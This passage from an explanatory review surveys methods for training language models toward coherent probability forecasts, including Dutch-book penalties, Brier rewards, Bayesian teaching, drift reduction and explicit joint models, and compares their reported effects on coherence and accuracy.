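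All of these tests use simple statements that are either true or false, such as that one mountain is higher than another. They don't show whether the same training would help with uncertain events, or with events that depend on each other for reasons other than logic.

Matta and colleagues use a similar idea in "reinforcement learning from exploitation", which penalises a model according to how much a bettor could gain from Dutch books built on four templates of related questions. The trained models were more structurally coherent than models fine-tuned on the Brier score, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. That fits Dragonevskiy's finding that a Brier score leaves some contradictions in place. But the method rewards something close to structural coherence, so this improvement is no evidence that the forecasts became more accurate.

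Matta and colleagues' measurements show why coherence scores need a second check. When they asked a Qwen model to state its confidence, its average error on the product rule was 0.060, compared with 0.257 when they measured confidence by sampling answers. The stated confidence had a low error because the model was nearly certain of almost everything, and probabilities that are all close to 1 nearly satisfy the product rule. But stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, stated confidence was higher for the right one about 56% of the time, compared with 83% for the sampling method.

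A bettor also needs to know during training which statements are logically related, but ordinary text doesn't include a list of them. Dragonevskiy therefore trained a small network to choose the bets. Half of the available bets exploited real contradictions, and the other half were decoys based on false logical relations. The network wasn't told which were which, but it learned to put 75% of its money on the real ones, and the model it trained became about as coherent as before. However, the model's accuracy on chains of reasoning was only 73.5%.

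### Training with other targets

Training on outcomes weakly encourages coherence, even without a penalty for incoherence, because incoherent forecasts lose accuracy. A model that gives 55% to an event and 55% to its opposite has a total squared error only 0.005 higher than one that gives 50% to each. Chance affects the error much more, since the squared error on a single 55% forecast is 0.20 if the event happens and 0.30 if it doesn't.

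Even so, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training on outcomes alone improved consistency by 44% on arbitrage measures and 19% on frequentist ones, although the detailed results discussed earlier support smaller gains. Accuracy also improved, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions.

The same study also found that training on a proper score can teach a model to avoid guessing. The model had to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and give the probability q that it was right. The Brier reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, stating 10% earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Models trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40%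 of the time. Adding one point for every right answer raised the average reward for the 10% guess to 0.11 and cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so misstating its confidence still couldn't raise the model's average reward.

"Bayesian teaching" fine-tunes a language model on the predictions of a Bayesian model. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models applied Bayes' rule badly. Training them this way improved their performance greatly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. The method requires a Bayesian model that can calculate the right update. The language model may also learn the Bayesian model's assumptions, so if the Bayesian model's likelihoods are wrong, the language model could give coherent probabilities that are wrong in the same way.

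Kim and colleagues used the model's own later answers as the target. Their training reduces the drift in a model's probabilities over a series of repeated answers by minimising

−Σₐ P_later(a) × ln P_earlier(a)

Here a ranges over the answer options, and training adjusts only the earlier probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained on just 20 questions.

The drift fell sharply, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. The next table compares Llama's Brier scores, summed over the answer options, on three tests of 100 to 200 questions. "Examples" means the prompt included five of the model's ordinary answers.

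| Test | Asked normally | Examples, no training | Examples and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.345 | 0.432 | 0.330 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 0.298 | 0.328 | 0.287 |
| Academic knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 0.563 | 0.509 | 0.512 |

On each test, Llama's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its accuracy when asked normally. For OLMo 3 7B, training worsened the Brier score on academic knowledge from 0.646 to 0.718 with five examples. Kim and colleagues accept that removing drift doesn't guarantee calibration. They also gave the trained models at least one example answer when measuring accuracy, although the training was meant to make examples unnecessary.

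The target is questionable because a model that gave the same probabilities to every question would have no drift. Llama's long series of answers without examples were also much less accurate than its normal answers, so there is no general reason to pull early answers towards later ones.

### Rewarding a whole set of answers

Most training scores one answer at a time, so it can't directly reward consistency between answers. *Revealed Rationality* proposes asking a model a batch of related questions and penalising it by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. A second model could search for batches that expose more contradictions. The paper cites a 2026 position paper by Pres and colleagues, which argues that many things people want from language models are forms of consistency between answers, and that developers should train for these directly. *Revealed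 Rationality* adds that de Finetti's theorem identifies which consistency conditions to impose.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models for self-consistency, but according to Dragonevskiy, it rewards agreement among a model's samples rather than coherent probabilities for related statements.

The profit also determines how training changes each answer. A small rise in an event's probability lowers the profit if the bettor buys tickets on that event and raises it if the bettor sells them, by the size of the rise times the number of tickets. In the rain example, the bettor sells a third of a ticket on rain and buys a third of a ticket on each kind of rain, so the penalty pushes the first probability down and the other two up equally strongly. Like a projection, the penalty does this regardless of which answer was wrong.

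Larger sets do rule out some lazy forecasters. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes a test that checks only whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but does badly on the 14 stock questions from Andrews and Sarkar. The near-certain Qwen model satisfied the product rule fairly well, but its confidence in the different answers to one question added up to several times the permitted total.

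But no set of questions can rule out every lazy forecaster. One who always gives each of the four stock ranges 25%, and adds these up correctly, is coherent. So is one who always gives the same range 100%. A forecaster can also avoid every penalty by treating all events as independent, but would then underestimate the risk of a leak at the factory with two safeguards. *Revealed Rationality* acknowledges that a coherent model's probabilities could be arbitrary, and recommends the penalty only as an addition to other training. To learn dependence, a model needs a reward based on outcomes, such as the log score for the combination of events that happened.

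### Writing down one joint model

A model could instead write down a single joint distribution and calculate every answer from it. For the shipment, three numbers are enough: a 50% chance of a strike, a 60% chance of a delay if there is a strike, and a 20% chance of a delay if there isn't. Every other probability for these two events follows from those three, so the answers can't contradict each other.

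Larger problems need a more compact form, such as a Bayesian network or a program that simulates the events. A full table for ten events has 1,023 free numbers. If each event depends directly on at most two earlier ones, a network needs no more than 35.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with Python in the ProteinWorld experiment supports this approach when the prompt states the dependencies. For a real plan, the model would also have to supply the dependencies, and calculating from its own numbers may not help. In Potash's test, such calculations beat direct answers less than half the time, and Chen and colleagues found that a learned rule of thumb often did better than exact updating. None of these experiments had a model build a network for real future events and then scored its forecasts against what happened.

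The network also has to be saved. If a model writes a new one in each conversation, the networks can contradict each other just as separate answers do.

A less obvious drawback of a single network is that it removes a warning sign. Potash found that larger contradictions went with larger errors, but a network's answers never contradict each other, even when it leaves out an important link. If the factory's network omits the common cause that can disable both safeguards, it will give a 1% risk of a leak, consistent with every other number it produces. The factory can recover some of the warning by asking the model directly for a few of the probabilities the network calculated. If the model puts the risk of a leak at 5%, someone should check whether the network is missing a link.
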